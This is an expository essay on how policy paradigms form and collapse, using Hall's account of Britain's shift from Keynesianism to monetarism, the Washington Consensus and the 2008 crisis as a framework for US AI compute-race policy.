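# How government policy paradigms about AI form, harden and collapse

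## What a policy paradigm is and how one replaces another

A policy paradigm is the shared, mostly unquestioned framework that policymakers use to define problems, rank goals and choose tools. The term got its standard meaning from the political scientist Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. British governments constantly adjusted taxes, spending and interest rates in those years, but the reasoning behind the adjustments changed fundamentally only once, when Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the Keynesian economics that had guided the Treasury for most of the postwar period with monetarism. Hall wanted to know what made that change different from the others.

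The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, because many officials in Washington came to share a settled view of it over the past decade. Four terms are needed to follow their debate. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly to include software and data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An export control is a law or rule that requires government permission before a product or technology goes to certain countries or people. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the sweeping controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 to slow China's progress in AI.

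The compute-race paradigm holds that the United States and China are racing to build decisive AI, that the first to succeed will gain a lasting advantage, and that control of chips determines who wins. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who doubts much of this, called a close version of it the "New Washington Consensus" in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. The name refers to the Washington Consensus, the free-market doctrine that once guided the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

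Hall's concept of a paradigm helps explain how a framework holds its place and what it takes to dislodge it. Calling a view a paradigm does not imply that it is false. Officials cannot work without some framework, and they can take a good one for granted as easily as a bad one.

### What Hall took from Kuhn

Hall borrowed the word "paradigm" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used it for achievements, such as Newton's mechanics, that for a time give a community of researchers its model problems and solutions. Most research takes place within a paradigm. Kuhn called this research normal science and likened it to puzzle-solving. Researchers assume that the theory is sound and that the puzzle has an answer, so if one of them fails to find it, colleagues blame the researcher and not the theory.

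An anomaly is a development that people working within the ruling paradigm did not predict and cannot explain in its terms. Kuhn argued from the history of astronomy, chemistry and physics that anomalies alone do not make scientists abandon a theory. Scientists set them aside for later, or make ad hoc changes to the theory until the conflict seems to go away. They give up a paradigm only when another is ready to replace it, so the decision always involves comparing the two with each other as well as with nature.

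This patience is sometimes justified. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point where the moon comes closest to the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. Occasionally someone proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law could stand and that the earlier mathematics had been wrong. Astronomers also tolerated a discrepancy in Mercury's motion, but that one was resolved only when Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory. At the time, nobody could tell which discrepancy came from a mathematical error and which from a flaw in the theory. An official who explains away an awkward event faces the same uncertainty, though the choice looks much easier in hindsight.

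Hall also adopted Kuhn's idea of incommensurability, which means that supporters of rival paradigms have no common measure for judging between them. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, and they use the same words in different senses. People who had learned from Newton what "space" meant, for example, laughed at Einstein's claim that it could curve. A new paradigm may also fail to answer questions that the old one answered. Some eighteenth-century chemists used phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, to explain why metals resemble one another. Lavoisier's successors had no explanation for the resemblance and stopped asking about it. Philosophers call this "Kuhn-loss", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*.

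Hall differed from Kuhn on how disputes between paradigms are settled. Kuhn thought that considerations within science, above all how well each theory solves puzzles, almost always decide scientific disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses this point against readers who took him for a sociologist of power. Hall expected disputes in government to be more political. When experts disagree and no agreed data can settle the argument, politicians have to choose which experts to believe. Their choice depends on who holds which office, on who commands money and attention, and on outside events. Hall therefore paid close attention to the locus of authority, the people or bodies whose judgment counts as decisive on a policy question, and expected it to shift before the paradigm did.

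He also expected paradigms to be hard to see from within. He wrote that the framework is "embedded in the very terminology through which policymakers communicate about their work". British officials had built Keynesian assumptions into the Treasury's computer model of the economy and into the annual budget procedure. Civil servants who ran the model or followed the procedure were applying Keynes's ideas, whether or not they had ever weighed them. Hardening means building a paradigm into rules, offices, budgets, careers and vocabulary in this way, so that it persists without anyone having to argue for it.

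### Three orders of change

Hall distinguished ordinary adjustment from a change of paradigm by dividing policy into goals, the tools for reaching them, and the settings of those tools. In his example, the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the tool might be a state pension, and the setting would be the level of the benefit. Raising the benefit is a first-order change, which alters the setting of a tool but leaves the tools and goals as they were.

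Hall took the example no further, but it can be extended. If the government replaced the pension with subsidised housing and free fuel for old people, that would be a second-order change, because the tools would change but the ranking of goals would not. If the government instead decided that cutting public debt mattered more than relieving hardship, closed the pension to new members and gave tax breaks for private saving, the settings, tools and ranking of goals would all change. That would be a third-order change, or a change of paradigm.

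Hall regarded all three as forms of learning, since in each case policymakers respond to experience. An earlier version of the argument, *Policy paradigms, social learning and the state* (Hall, 1990), used first-, second- and third-order "learning" where the later article uses "change". "Change" is the safer word because, as Hall noted in 1993, a government that learns does not necessarily improve, just as a child can learn bad habits.

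He took his examples of first-order change from British budgets. Every year, and often more than once, the Treasury adjusted taxes, spending and borrowing based on how the economy had responded to the last round. Civil servants dominated the process because they controlled both the forecasts and the advice that reached the chancellor, Britain's finance minister. A prime minister could pressure them, as Edward Heath did when he pushed for all-out growth in 1972, but other ministers had almost no influence. Business groups and trade unions lobbied the Treasury before each budget, but it mostly ignored them.

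Cash limits, which the government applied broadly from 1976, were a second-order change. Until then the Treasury had planned public spending by volume. It settled how much departments would buy and build, and the bill rose with prices. In 1974–75 spending apparently came out £4.9 billion higher than published plans and announced changes could explain. Treasury officials had already devised a fixed ceiling in pounds on what each department could spend, and they had tried it on public building programmes before extending it. The new tool gave the Treasury far more control over spending ministers but did not change what the government was trying to achieve.

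A less successful second-order change had come in 1971, when officials at the Bank of England persuaded the government to replace direct limits on bank lending with control through interest rates. Their studies had wrongly convinced them that the public's demand for money was stable enough for this to work. Lending grew faster than expected, Heath balked at the interest rate rises the Bank proposed, and the money supply grew by 60 percent in 1972–73. The government went back to direct limits but kept its Keynesian framework.

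From such cases Hall concluded that ordinary adjustments do not add up to a change of paradigm. A government can revise its settings every year and replace its tools every few years without moving closer to new goals, because it judges each revision by its existing goals. How often policy changes is therefore a poor guide to whether the paradigm is in trouble. Hall's history does suggest, however, that an ordinary adjustment can help to cause a crisis. He traced some of the later turmoil in the government debt market to the 1971 reform, and that turmoil helped to weaken the Labour government of 1974–79.

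### From Keynesian to monetarist policy

The third-order change began around 1976 but mostly came after the 1979 election. Keynesians thought the private economy was unstable and that governments should steady it by adjusting taxes and spending. Since a 1944 white paper, British governments had believed they could reduce unemployment this way. Monetarists thought the private economy was stable and that government intervention disturbed it. They believed that inflation came from excessive growth in the money supply, and that unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" set by conditions in the labour market, whatever the chancellor did with the budget. More data on unemployment could not settle the disagreement, because Keynesians thought the government should act when unemployment rose, while monetarists thought the rise was largely outside its responsibility.

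The trouble started with an anomaly in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Keynesian policy had long relied on the Phillips curve, a relationship under which inflation falls when unemployment rises and vice versa. Hall thought ordinary bad economic news would not have shaken the paradigm. This combination was worse because Keynesians had not foreseen it and could not fully explain it, which made officials likely to mishandle it.

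British economic policy failed repeatedly between 1973 and 1976. In 1973 the government underestimated inflation and signed cost-of-living agreements that drove it higher. In March 1974 the Treasury, unable to judge how the jump in oil prices was affecting firms, endorsed a rise in company taxes that it had to offset with emergency relief that autumn. The Treasury also badly misjudged public spending and borrowing in 1974–75. In the spring of 1976 an attempt to lower the pound slightly set off a run on the currency, which ended with an appeal to the IMF and severe spending cuts.

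Governments tried to regain control by adding new instruments to Keynesian policy. Hall used the term "stretching" for ad hoc additions like these, which let a paradigm cover an anomaly but make it less coherent. The most prominent were the incomes policies of 1972–73 and 1975–77, through which governments tried to hold down wage rises. Many Keynesians blamed inflation on wage pressure, so these policies had a logic. But much of the appeal of Keynesian management had been that a government could steer the economy as a whole without interfering with individual firms and workers. Ministers now spent years in tortuous pay negotiations with trade unions, which damaged both their own authority and the theory's.

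In 1976–77 the Labour government also experimented with targets for the growth of the money supply. James Callaghan, the prime minister, told his party's conference in 1976 that people used to think "you could spend your way out of a recession" and that the option no longer existed. *The Oratory of James Callaghan* (Meredith, 2013) credits the speech to Callaghan's son-in-law, Peter Jay. Given the monetary targets, the spending cuts and the speech, some analysts have dated British monetarism from 1976 rather than from Thatcher.

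Hall disagreed, because Labour ministers had adopted some of the monetarists' tools but still held themselves responsible for unemployment and still believed in incomes policies and in managing demand through the budget. He called them "unbelieving monetarists". To tell whether a paradigm has been stretched or replaced, an observer therefore has to find out how policymakers rank their goals, not just which measures they adopt. The distinction is useful but hard to apply while events are under way, because a tool that officials adopt under duress looks the same from outside as one they believe in.

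While policy was going wrong, authority over it shifted away from the Treasury, which had held a near monopoly on economic judgment. By 1976 distrustful members of Parliament had forced the government to publish details of its secret economic model. In 1977 the prime minister overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank of England on several key issues. The chancellor lost confidence in his own officials, and an unusual number of them left.

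Outsiders filled the gap as new research institutes opened, some of them using the newly public model, banks and brokers enlarged their economics departments, and newspapers ran more and better commentary. Traders in government debt and foreign exchange put blunter pressure on the government, which needed their money and so had to pay attention to their beliefs. Monetarism was popular among them, and the journalists William Rees-Mogg and Samuel Brittan argued for it in the press. It also had the advantage of being a complete alternative that American economists had already worked out in detail. Its main rival, the programme of the Cambridge Economic Policy Group, remained close to Keynesianism and lost credibility when some of its central predictions failed in 1975–76.

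By 1975 the argument had reached party politics. Thatcher and her ally Keith Joseph wanted answers to Britain's economic problems and a way to attack first the leaders of their own Conservative Party and then Labour. Monetarism gave them both. It gave Conservatives new grounds for policies many of them had long favoured, such as lower public spending and weaker unions. It was also easy to explain to voters that if the government held the money supply to a strict target, unions that demanded too much pay would put their own members out of work.

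The Conservatives won the election of May 1979. Hall judged that the collapse of Labour's incomes policy the previous winter probably helped them more than any enthusiasm for monetarism. Incomes policy was one of the last additions to the old paradigm, and its failure helped bring to power a party that happened to have a new one.

Thatcher then entrenched the change by filling the cabinet's main economic committees with supporters of the new approach, appointing an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and promoting civil servants who were sympathetic or at least pliable. For several years she and a few advisers practically dictated the outlines of economic policy. Inflation replaced unemployment as the first concern, and control of the money supply replaced the budget as the main tool. The government abolished incomes policies, exchange controls and limits on bank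 lending. By 1982 the working routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England, and the language officials used in them, had shifted decisively. The change also brought a loss of the kind Kuhn described, since macroeconomic policy no longer had to address how a government should secure full employment, which had once been the central question of British economic policy.

Within a few years the new government's favourite tool, strict targets for the money supply, had failed too. Officials could not meet the targets, and by 1985 they had persuaded ministers to all but abandon them. Hall classed this as another second-order change because the ranking of goals survived it, an example of a paradigm outlasting the tool most closely identified with it.

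### What experts and ideas contributed

Politicians and journalists led the move from Keynesianism to monetarism and imposed it on the civil service, while British economists remained overwhelmingly Keynesian. Hall found that the great majority of the government's own economists were almost as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970. By contrast, officials and specialists led the changes to budgets, cash limits and lending controls, and outsiders had little influence. Economists still mattered to the move to monetarism, because without the American monetarists Thatcher would have had no worked-out doctrine to adopt, and failed predictions did hurt the Cambridge group. But the case is evidence against the view that majority expert opinion determines whether a policy paradigm survives.

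Hall argued that even if politicians decided the matter, monetarism influenced policy and did not just justify what Conservatives already wanted. He supported this by comparing Thatcher with Heath. Both led Conservative governments that had promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller state, and both faced rising unemployment and loud demands for stimulus from business and the unions. Heath reversed course and Thatcher did not. Hall's explanation is that Heath had no economic theory behind his programme, so under pressure he had only Keynesian reasoning to fall back on, which supported stimulus, while Thatcher had a theory that gave her reasons to refuse.

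Two governments are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Hall acknowledged that Thatcher had watched Heath's reversal and drawn her own lesson from it. A later episode is better evidence for his argument. In 1986–87, Thatcher accepted the kind of stimulus she had refused in 1980–81. Her temperament had presumably not changed much in six years, but monetarism, the theory she could appeal to, had lost coherence and credibility.

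Hall offered his sequence as a set of hypotheses drawn from one country and one field, and scholars have since questioned how well it applies elsewhere, especially after the financial crisis of 2008. Hall himself expected fully developed paradigms mainly where policy is technical and depends on specialised knowledge, and he named arms control and energy as likely examples. He expected them to be strongest where officials stay in their posts for a long time, with the British civil service as the extreme case. AI policy in the United States fits the first condition much better than the second, since each new president replaces the senior officials. Hall thought that a looser set of ideas, or even a single metaphor such as the "war on drugs", could still direct policy where a full paradigm is missing.

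## The rise and decline of the Washington Consensus

Hall drew his model from a single government, but the Washington Consensus spread through dozens of developing countries in the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Washington Consensus as transnational policy paradigm*, the sociologist Sarah Babb (2012) used Hall's theory to explain how it spread. She focuses on two lenders based in Washington: the IMF, which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, and the World Bank, which lends for development. Economists dominate the staff of both, so the two institutions resemble the technical bureaucracies in which Hall expected paradigms to take hold.

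### From the debt crisis to a list of ten reforms

In the decades after the Second World War, many developing countries tried to industrialise by restricting imports so that local firms could make the same goods. Their governments also owned many of the largest companies. Development economists supported these policies with theories that poor economies worked differently from rich ones. The results in Latin America looked good for a long time, with output per person rising by about 80 percent between 1960 and 1979.

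By the 1970s much of this growth depended on loans from American and other foreign banks. Interest rates then jumped as the US Federal Reserve fought inflation at home, and in August 1982 Mexico announced it could not keep up its debt payments. Other governments followed, and banks stopped lending to most of the region. Latin American output per person shrank by 0.6 percent a year over the 1980s, and by the end of the decade average inflation was close to 500 percent. Defenders of the older policies could blame American interest rates, but indebted governments still needed new loans, and the lenders wanted different policies.

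In 1985 James Baker, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed the Baker Plan, under which the World Bank and the regional development banks would lend to governments that privatised state companies, reformed their taxes and opened up to trade and foreign investment. The World Bank had started making "structural adjustment" loans of this type in 1980, but only on a small scale, partly because many Republicans in Congress distrusted the Bank. Babb traces the Washington Consensus to Baker, who saw that such loans could both keep debtors paying American banks and open their economies.

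The name came four years later from an economist at the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. John Williamson (2009), in *A Short History of the Washington Consensus*, recalled telling a congressional committee that Latin American governments deserved debt relief because they were changing their policies. The congressmen did not believe him, so his institute organised a conference to check. To make sure that the authors of the country studies covered the same ground, Williamson (1990), in *What Washington Means by Policy Reform*, listed ten policies on which he thought Washington broadly agreed:

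1. Fiscal discipline, meaning small budget deficits.
2. Less public spending on subsidies and more on basic education, health care and infrastructure.
3. A broad tax base with moderate rates.
4. Market-determined interest rates that stay above inflation.
5. A competitive exchange rate, low enough for exports to grow.
6. Freer trade, starting with the removal of import licences.
7. Openness to foreign direct investment, such as foreign-owned factories.
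8. Privatisation of state companies.
9. Deregulation, especially of barriers to starting new firms.
10. Secure property rights.

Williamson himself disagreed with parts of the Consensus in the paper that named it. He thought public ownership could be better for services such as water and public transport, and he wanted to keep well-targeted subsidies. He reported little support for making the free movement of financial capital a priority. He also noted that growth had not yet returned to Bolivia and Mexico after they stabilised their economies, and he asked what Washington might have to add to its advice.

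Within a decade the phrase meant something much more extreme. Williamson (2000), in *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, collected examples of writers using it to mean a "new imperialism" or "bashing of the state". He had deliberately left out monetarism, supply-side tax cuts and minimal government, which he considered fads that had already passed. But most of his ten reforms reduced the role of government, because the policies they replaced had relied on it so heavily, and readers could easily mistake that for hostility to government in general. He also reported the economist Ravi Kanbur's suggestion that the lenders' staff had asked for more liberalisation than they expected to get, and that borrowers mistook these initial demands for the doctrine itself.

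Williamson rejected this use of the phrase but accepted its use as a name for whatever the IMF, the World Bank and the US government were advising at the time. Their advice moved away from his list during the 1990s, and he disowned some of the changes. The lenders' version matters more than his for a study of paradigms. His list contained only policy tools, and he took for granted that the goals were growth, low inflation, a sustainable balance of payments and a fair distribution of income. Babb locates the paradigm in what the lenders did, which was to use loans to pursue market reform in developing countries.

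### How the Consensus hardened

A government that wanted a loan signed a letter setting out the amount, the repayment schedule and the policies it promised to adopt. The lender paid in instalments and could stop if a review found that the government had broken its promises. This practice is known as conditionality. The IMF's conditions had mostly concerned deficits and the money supply, but from 1986 it also required reforms such as privatisation and freer trade. By the late 1980s loans for policy reform made up 20 to 30 percent of the World Bank's annual payments, and the Bank had dropped its official 10 percent limit on them.

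The IMF and the World Bank worked closely together. Private banks and investors often waited for the IMF's approval before they lent, so a government that refused the IMF could lose far more than the IMF's own money. The pressure varied by country. By Babb's count, Argentina took seven policy loans from the IMF and nineteen from the World Bank between 1986 and 2000, while China took one from each. Many African governments collected a first instalment, broke the terms and then signed a new agreement. Strategic allies of the United States received lighter punishment for not complying.

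Loan conditions worked best where someone inside the government already agreed with them. Finance ministries and central banks handled the negotiations, and many of their senior officials, especially in Latin America, had graduate degrees from American or British universities. When such people held the top posts, governments often went further than the lenders asked. The loans also helped reforming governments stay in office. Babb concludes that the lenders changed national policy mostly by strengthening their allies in domestic politics, and less by forcing opponents to comply.

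Shared training made these alliances easier. Economics had become an international profession led by American universities, and its mainstream had regained confidence in markets in the 1970s. British monetarism had lacked such backing from economists. Still, academic economics supported the reforms much more than it supported the lending. No theory of the time recommended that international agencies pay governments to liberalise, and some Republicans used free-market economics to argue for abolishing the agencies.

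The lenders and their allies also agreed on how to measure success. Williamson had meant his list as a baseline for judging how far each country had carried out the reforms, and carrying them out came to count as success in itself. *Goodbye Washington Consensus, Hello Washington Confusion?*, a review by the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik (2006) of the World Bank's own study of the 1990s, highlighted the study's admission that broad principles had turned into a few simple instructions: minimise deficits, inflation and tariffs, and maximise privatisation and financial liberalisation. The assumption was that going further was always better. A country could do well by these standards long before anyone knew whether its economy would grow.

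### The anomalies of 1990 to 2001

The reforms should most obviously have worked in Latin America, where governments liberalised on a scale with few precedents. Average inflation there had fallen below 10 percent by the end of the 1990s. Output per person grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1997 but fell by 0.1 percent a year from 1998 to 2003. From 1980 to 1999 it rose by only 11 percent in total, a small fraction of the gain in the previous two decades under the old policies. The share of people in poverty fell only from 48 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 2003.

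Defenders answered that governments had not reformed enough. Anne Krueger made this argument as acting head of the IMF in her speech *Meant Well, Tried Little, Failed Much* (2004). An IMF study the following year argued that governments had preferred reforms with low initial costs, such as privatisation, to harder work on courts and labour markets. Williamson blamed overvalued exchange rates and the failure to smooth out booms and slumps. These explanations have some force, since the region also suffered badly when investors fled emerging markets in 1997–98. But no country completes every possible reform, so defenders can always blame a country's disappointing results on stopping too soon.

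In the former Soviet Union, output collapsed. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998. World Bank economists wrote in an article published by the IMF (2006) that everyone had expected a difficult transition, but not losses so deep or so long. Even the best-performing economies needed more than a decade to regain their starting level of income per person.

Russia had privatised quickly, partly by distributing vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares, and well-connected insiders ended up with much of the property. Williamson agreed that this method had allowed an elite to plunder state assets, but he denied that Washington had ever particularly favoured vouchers. He thought privatising well was more important than doing it fast. Others at the World Bank and the US Treasury concluded that markets needed bankruptcy law and independent courts, and the lenders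 began to make loans conditional on such "governance" reforms.

The Asian crisis of 1997 was harder to blame on governments failing to follow the Consensus's advice. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea had grown quickly for years, and their budgets were fairly sound. After Thailand devalued its currency in July, foreign investors pulled their money out of one country after another. Indonesia's output fell by about 13 percent in 1998. Its agreement with the IMF contained more than 100 conditions, some on subjects as remote from the currency crisis as company merger rules.

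Williamson held the IMF mainly responsible for the crisis because in the mid-1990s it had urged governments to remove controls on financial flows, a policy he had left off his list. His critics could reply that the IMF's advice departed less from the consensus than he suggested. Stanley Fischer, then the World Bank's chief economist and later second in command at the IMF, had warned him in 1989 that much of Washington probably wanted free capital flows but had not focused on the question.

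Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's chief economist during the crisis, argued that the IMF had made it worse. According to Babb, the US Treasury pressed the Bank to dismiss him. Supporters of the Consensus responded with new standards for banks and more caution about how fast countries should open their financial markets. They could also point to South Korea, where the government had directed cheap credit to favoured industries and left firms deep in debt. The crisis could therefore be used to argue against both free capital markets and the state-led development that critics admired.

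Argentina was a more embarrassing failure, because the IMF had promoted it as a success for much of the decade. In 1991 the government fixed the peso at one US dollar under a currency board, which allowed it to issue pesos only if it held dollars to back them. Inflation, which had peaked above 3,000 percent, almost disappeared. But Brazil, a major trading partner, devalued its currency in January 1999, which left the peso overvalued against it. The IMF committed $22 billion in 2001, but Argentina still defaulted. In 2002 output fell by about 11 percent, and the poverty rate reached 45 percent, roughly twice its level in 1999.

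According to the IMF's (2004) summary, its evaluation office put most of the blame on Argentine policymakers but also criticised the IMF for backing policies for too long that could not sustain the fixed rate. MercoPress (2004) reported that Krueger listed causes including overspending, stalled reforms and a heavily regulated labour market. Williamson argued that Argentina had broken two of his ten rules, on exchange rates and budgets, and that the reforms it did carry out had nothing to do with the collapse. This argument defends his list persuasively but defends the lenders less well, because by then they advised countries either to float their currencies or to fix them firmly, for example through a currency board. Argentina's fixed rate followed this later advice even though it broke Williamson's rule on exchange rates.

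China was the opposite kind of anomaly because it succeeded without taking the advice. Like India, it made more use of markets but kept high trade barriers, privatised little and intervened heavily in industry. Growth in these and a few other Asian countries was the main reason the world had about 400 million fewer people in extreme poverty in 2001 than two decades earlier. Rodrik remarked that, given their policies, China and India would have been better evidence for the Consensus if they had failed.

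His main example was ownership. Russia gave investors formal private property, but minority shareholders soon found that it was worth little without honest courts. China let local governments own many new rural companies. Because those governments shared in the profits, they had a reason to protect the companies, and entrepreneurs felt safe enough to invest. China had secured property in practice, as the tenth item on the list required, without the privatization called for in the eighth.

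Defenders of the consensus could reply with an argument that Williamson had used about South Korea and Taiwan. He noted that most other developing countries had intervened even more and grown more slowly, while Hong Kong had grown just as fast with almost no intervention. He attributed the fast growth to what these economies had in common, such as careful budgets, high savings and a focus on education. The reply is reasonable, but it supports only a general case for prudence and markets, which is much weaker than a case for ten specific reforms.

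By the early 2000s the list had roughly doubled. Rodrik counted ten additions, among them anti-corruption measures, flexible labour markets, independent central banks, financial codes and social safety nets. Hall would call this stretching the paradigm. One addition, advice to choose either a firmly fixed or a freely floating exchange rate, contradicted the original aim of keeping the rate competitive.

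Rodrik objected that nobody could ever show that the longer list was wrong. If a country reformed its trade, budget and property law and still did not grow, an adviser could point to its labour market, then to its safety nets or its political system. But the additions also had a basis in research, because economists had by then found strong evidence that countries with secure property rights became richer over the long run. Rodrik accepted this but thought it did little to explain how growth begins, since China and India had both taken off without a large change in their institutions.

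### Competing accounts of its end

Rodrik thought that belief in the Consensus had ended by 2006. His best evidence was the World Bank study, which rejected any universal set of rules and recommended modest, selective reforms. Instead of a list of policies, he proposed that economists first find the main obstacle to investment in a country and then design a policy to address it. If credit was scarce and expensive, as he thought it was in Brazil, making it easier to do business would only raise the demand for loans and push interest rates up further. He thought El Salvador had the opposite problem, with plenty of money but few profitable uses for it. He admitted that it was hard to get the Bank's own country economists to give up the old approach.

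Their reluctance fits Babb's account, in which the practice survived even as the belief weakened. Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, said in 2009 that "the old Washington consensus is over". Yet loans for policy reform still made up more than 30 percent of the World Bank's lending, and their share rose above 50 percent during the financial crisis. The Bank had stopped using the term "structural adjustment" after 2004 and now called these loans "development policy loans". A study of its loan conditions from 2006 to 2008 found that 19 percent concerned privatisation or the commercialisation of public services. Both lenders increasingly required governments to act before receiving any money, which made the conditions harder to evade.

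Babb applied Hall's test for paradigm change and found no rival framework that met it. Even Brazil and China, which no longer needed the lenders, kept inflation fairly low and promoted exports. She classed their industrial policies as second-order variations on the old paradigm. That may overstate the Consensus's reach, because a framework broad enough to include China in the 2000s would exclude very few governments. Her evidence is stronger on what the lenders did than on what national governments believed.

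Other economists have since argued that the reforms worked after all, including William Easterly, who had been one of the critics. His 2019 paper, *In Search of Reforms for Growth*, tracks signs of very bad policy, such as inflation above 40 percent or a badly overvalued currency. The share of countries with inflation above 20 percent reached about 40 percent in 1995 and later fell to around 5 percent, so critics had pronounced the reforms a failure before many countries had finished them. Growth in Latin America and Africa recovered after 2000, and countries whose policy results improved more tended to grow more.

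Unlike Easterly, Kevin Grier and Robin Grier (2021) claimed in *The Washington consensus works* that the reforms caused the recovery. They identified 49 large and lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom among 141 countries between 1970 and 2015. Countries with such reforms were 16 percent richer ten years later, according to Marginal Revolution's summary, *The Washington Consensus Works* (2020). Conversable Economist's *Reconsidering the Washington Consensus* (2021) reviewed a collection of papers that also found benefits, including a rise of 2.66 percentage points in annual growth after countries opened to trade. In one of these papers, Belinda Archibong, Brahima Coulibaly and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala found that growth in African countries that reformed declined at first and improved only over the past two decades. Their findings also appear in *Washington Consensus reforms and economic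 performance in sub-Saharan Africa*.

Critics were not convinced. The studies depend on estimating how a country would have done without reform, in some cases by constructing an artificial country for comparison. Developing Economics' *The Washington Counterfactual* (2021) contrasted these estimates with the record of the 1980s and 1990s, when poverty, health and education tended to worsen in indebted countries that reformed. Grier and Grier's sample was also selective, since it counted only reforms that lasted and left out governments that tried to liberalise and gave up, perhaps because the results were bad. The recovery after 2000 also coincided with high commodity prices and debt relief for poor countries.

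The newer evidence makes it hard to argue that the reforms simply failed, but it does not show that each item on the list helped, or that the people who bore the early losses shared in the later gains. It also means that some of the anomalies of the 1990s may have been puzzles that the existing theory could eventually solve, as Newtonian theory did with the motion of the moon's perigee.

### Capital controls and a "new Washington consensus"

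The IMF changed its position most clearly on capital controls, which limit the movement of money across borders. Around 2010 it acknowledged that controls could sometimes help, and in late 2012 it adopted a formal "institutional view". It still expected countries to benefit from open capital markets in the long run, but it no longer presumed that full liberalisation suited every country at all times. It also accepted temporary controls on sudden inflows, as long as governments did not use them to avoid necessary changes in budgets or interest rates. This second-order change brought the IMF closer to the position in the 1990 paper.

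In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in a speech at the Brookings Institution that earlier policymakers had been wrong to assume that markets always allocate capital productively and that economic integration would make other countries more open. He said the United States had lost industrial capacity and had come to depend on China for important goods. He defended public investment in semiconductors and clean energy, along with tight export controls on a narrow set of advanced technologies. Sullivan mentioned that some people were calling this a "new Washington consensus", a phrase Henry Farrell later used for AI policy.

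This was close to a third-order change in American economic policy, because it ranked national security and domestic industry above efficient trade. It was not a new model for developing countries, and neither lender made it a condition of loans. Dani Rodrik had earlier used the phrase in a nearly opposite sense in *Is there a New Washington Consensus?* He wrote that if there was a new consensus, it was that each country had to write its own rules at home.

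### Enforcement and the missing successor

Thatcher could fill her own government with supporters, but the IMF and the World Bank had to influence governments they did not run. Conditional loans gave them that influence, but some officials complied without accepting the ideas and had little reason to defend them when results were poor. Babb contrasts this with Keynesian economics after the Second World War, which spread mostly without coercion and took a different form in each country. Large lending bureaucracies preferred one standard set of policies, so when those policies failed, it looked as if the whole approach had failed.

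She also argues that conditionality put the ideas to a test that they might not otherwise have faced. People could judge a dam the World Bank paid for on its own merits, but when the Bank asked governments to accept years of hardship in return for lasting growth, it invited people to judge its economics by whether growth came.

Governments that disliked the results could stop borrowing if they had the means. Middle-income countries built up large currency reserves so that they would not need the IMF again, and several repaid their loans early with public ceremony. The IMF approved fourteen lending arrangements in East and Southeast Asia between 1986 and 1996 and none between 2004 and 2010. In Latin America, voters elected left-wing leaders who had campaigned against the reforms. Argentina's president, Néstor Kirchner, said in 2005 that "there is life after the IMF". The lenders lost authority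 over these countries while the US Treasury still supported conditional lending.

No other institution took over that authority. To replace the Washington Consensus as monetarism had replaced Keynesian policy in Britain, a new model would have needed support from economists, adoption by many governments and an international body able to enforce it. Babb thought this unlikely because rich countries disagreed with emerging powers and with one another, Washington was divided, and development economists no longer shared a view. She expected the poorest governments to keep following the lenders' rules while stronger ones bargained over the rules or avoided the lenders.

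## Why the 2008 financial crisis did not bring a new paradigm

The Washington Consensus declined without a successor, and something similar happened in rich countries after the 2008 financial crisis. Their governments had followed what scholars usually call neoliberalism, a framework that grew out of the monetarism of the 1970s and 1980s. In *Of Paradigms and Power*, Carstensen and Matthijs (2018) define it as the belief that markets are the main source of growth, that stable prices matter more than full employment, and that governments should intervene mainly to correct market failures.

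The crisis contradicted much of the existing paradigm. Regulators had relied on banks' own risk models, which assumed that market prices were a good guide to what assets were worth. In 2007–08 those prices collapsed, banks stopped lending to one another, and governments had to rescue them. In Truthout's *Paradigms Lost*, from about early 2011, the political economist Mark Blyth put the cost so far at $2–3 trillion.

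At first governments did roughly what Keynes would have recommended. In October 2008 Britain announced a bank rescue worth 28 percent of its annual output, then cut taxes and raised spending to support demand. Germany's leaders disliked deficits but adopted a stimulus worth 1.6 percent of output, the largest programme in Europe.

In 2010, as Greece's debt crisis worsened, most of these governments changed course. That June the G20, the group of large economies, called for lower deficits, and the European Central Bank warned that consumers might respond to government borrowing by saving for future taxes. That month a new British government also announced tax rises and spending cuts worth 7 percent of output. Under Hall's theory, an anomaly as large as the 2008 crisis should have endangered the paradigm, but by 2010 the paradigm seemed to have survived.

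### Blyth's argument that authority outweighs evidence

Blyth (2013), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, argued that Hall had combined two incompatible explanations of how governments learn. In the one he called "Bayesian", after a statistical rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, officials move from first-order to third-order change as their errors accumulate. This assumes that people on all sides can recognise a failure by the same standard. The explanation he called "constructivist" assumes no shared standard. Each paradigm's supporters interpret events in their own way, so whether a policy has failed depends on whose interpretation wins.

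The constructivist explanation follows from Hall's idea, taken from Kuhn, that paradigms are incommensurable. If so, bad results cannot simply accumulate until everyone agrees that a paradigm has failed. Blyth thought this applied even to the British change of the 1970s. According to the summary of his argument in Emptywheel's *Paradigm Change Through Authority and Arguments about Truth*, Keynesians could explain the bad economic results in their own terms, and the decisive step came when monetarists persuaded others to see them as a failure of Keynesianism.

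Blyth considered the 2008 crisis a much better test of what changes paradigms, about as close to a perfect natural experiment as politics offers. If evidence drove paradigm change, the crisis should have produced a new paradigm. It did not, and he concluded that authority matters more than evidence.

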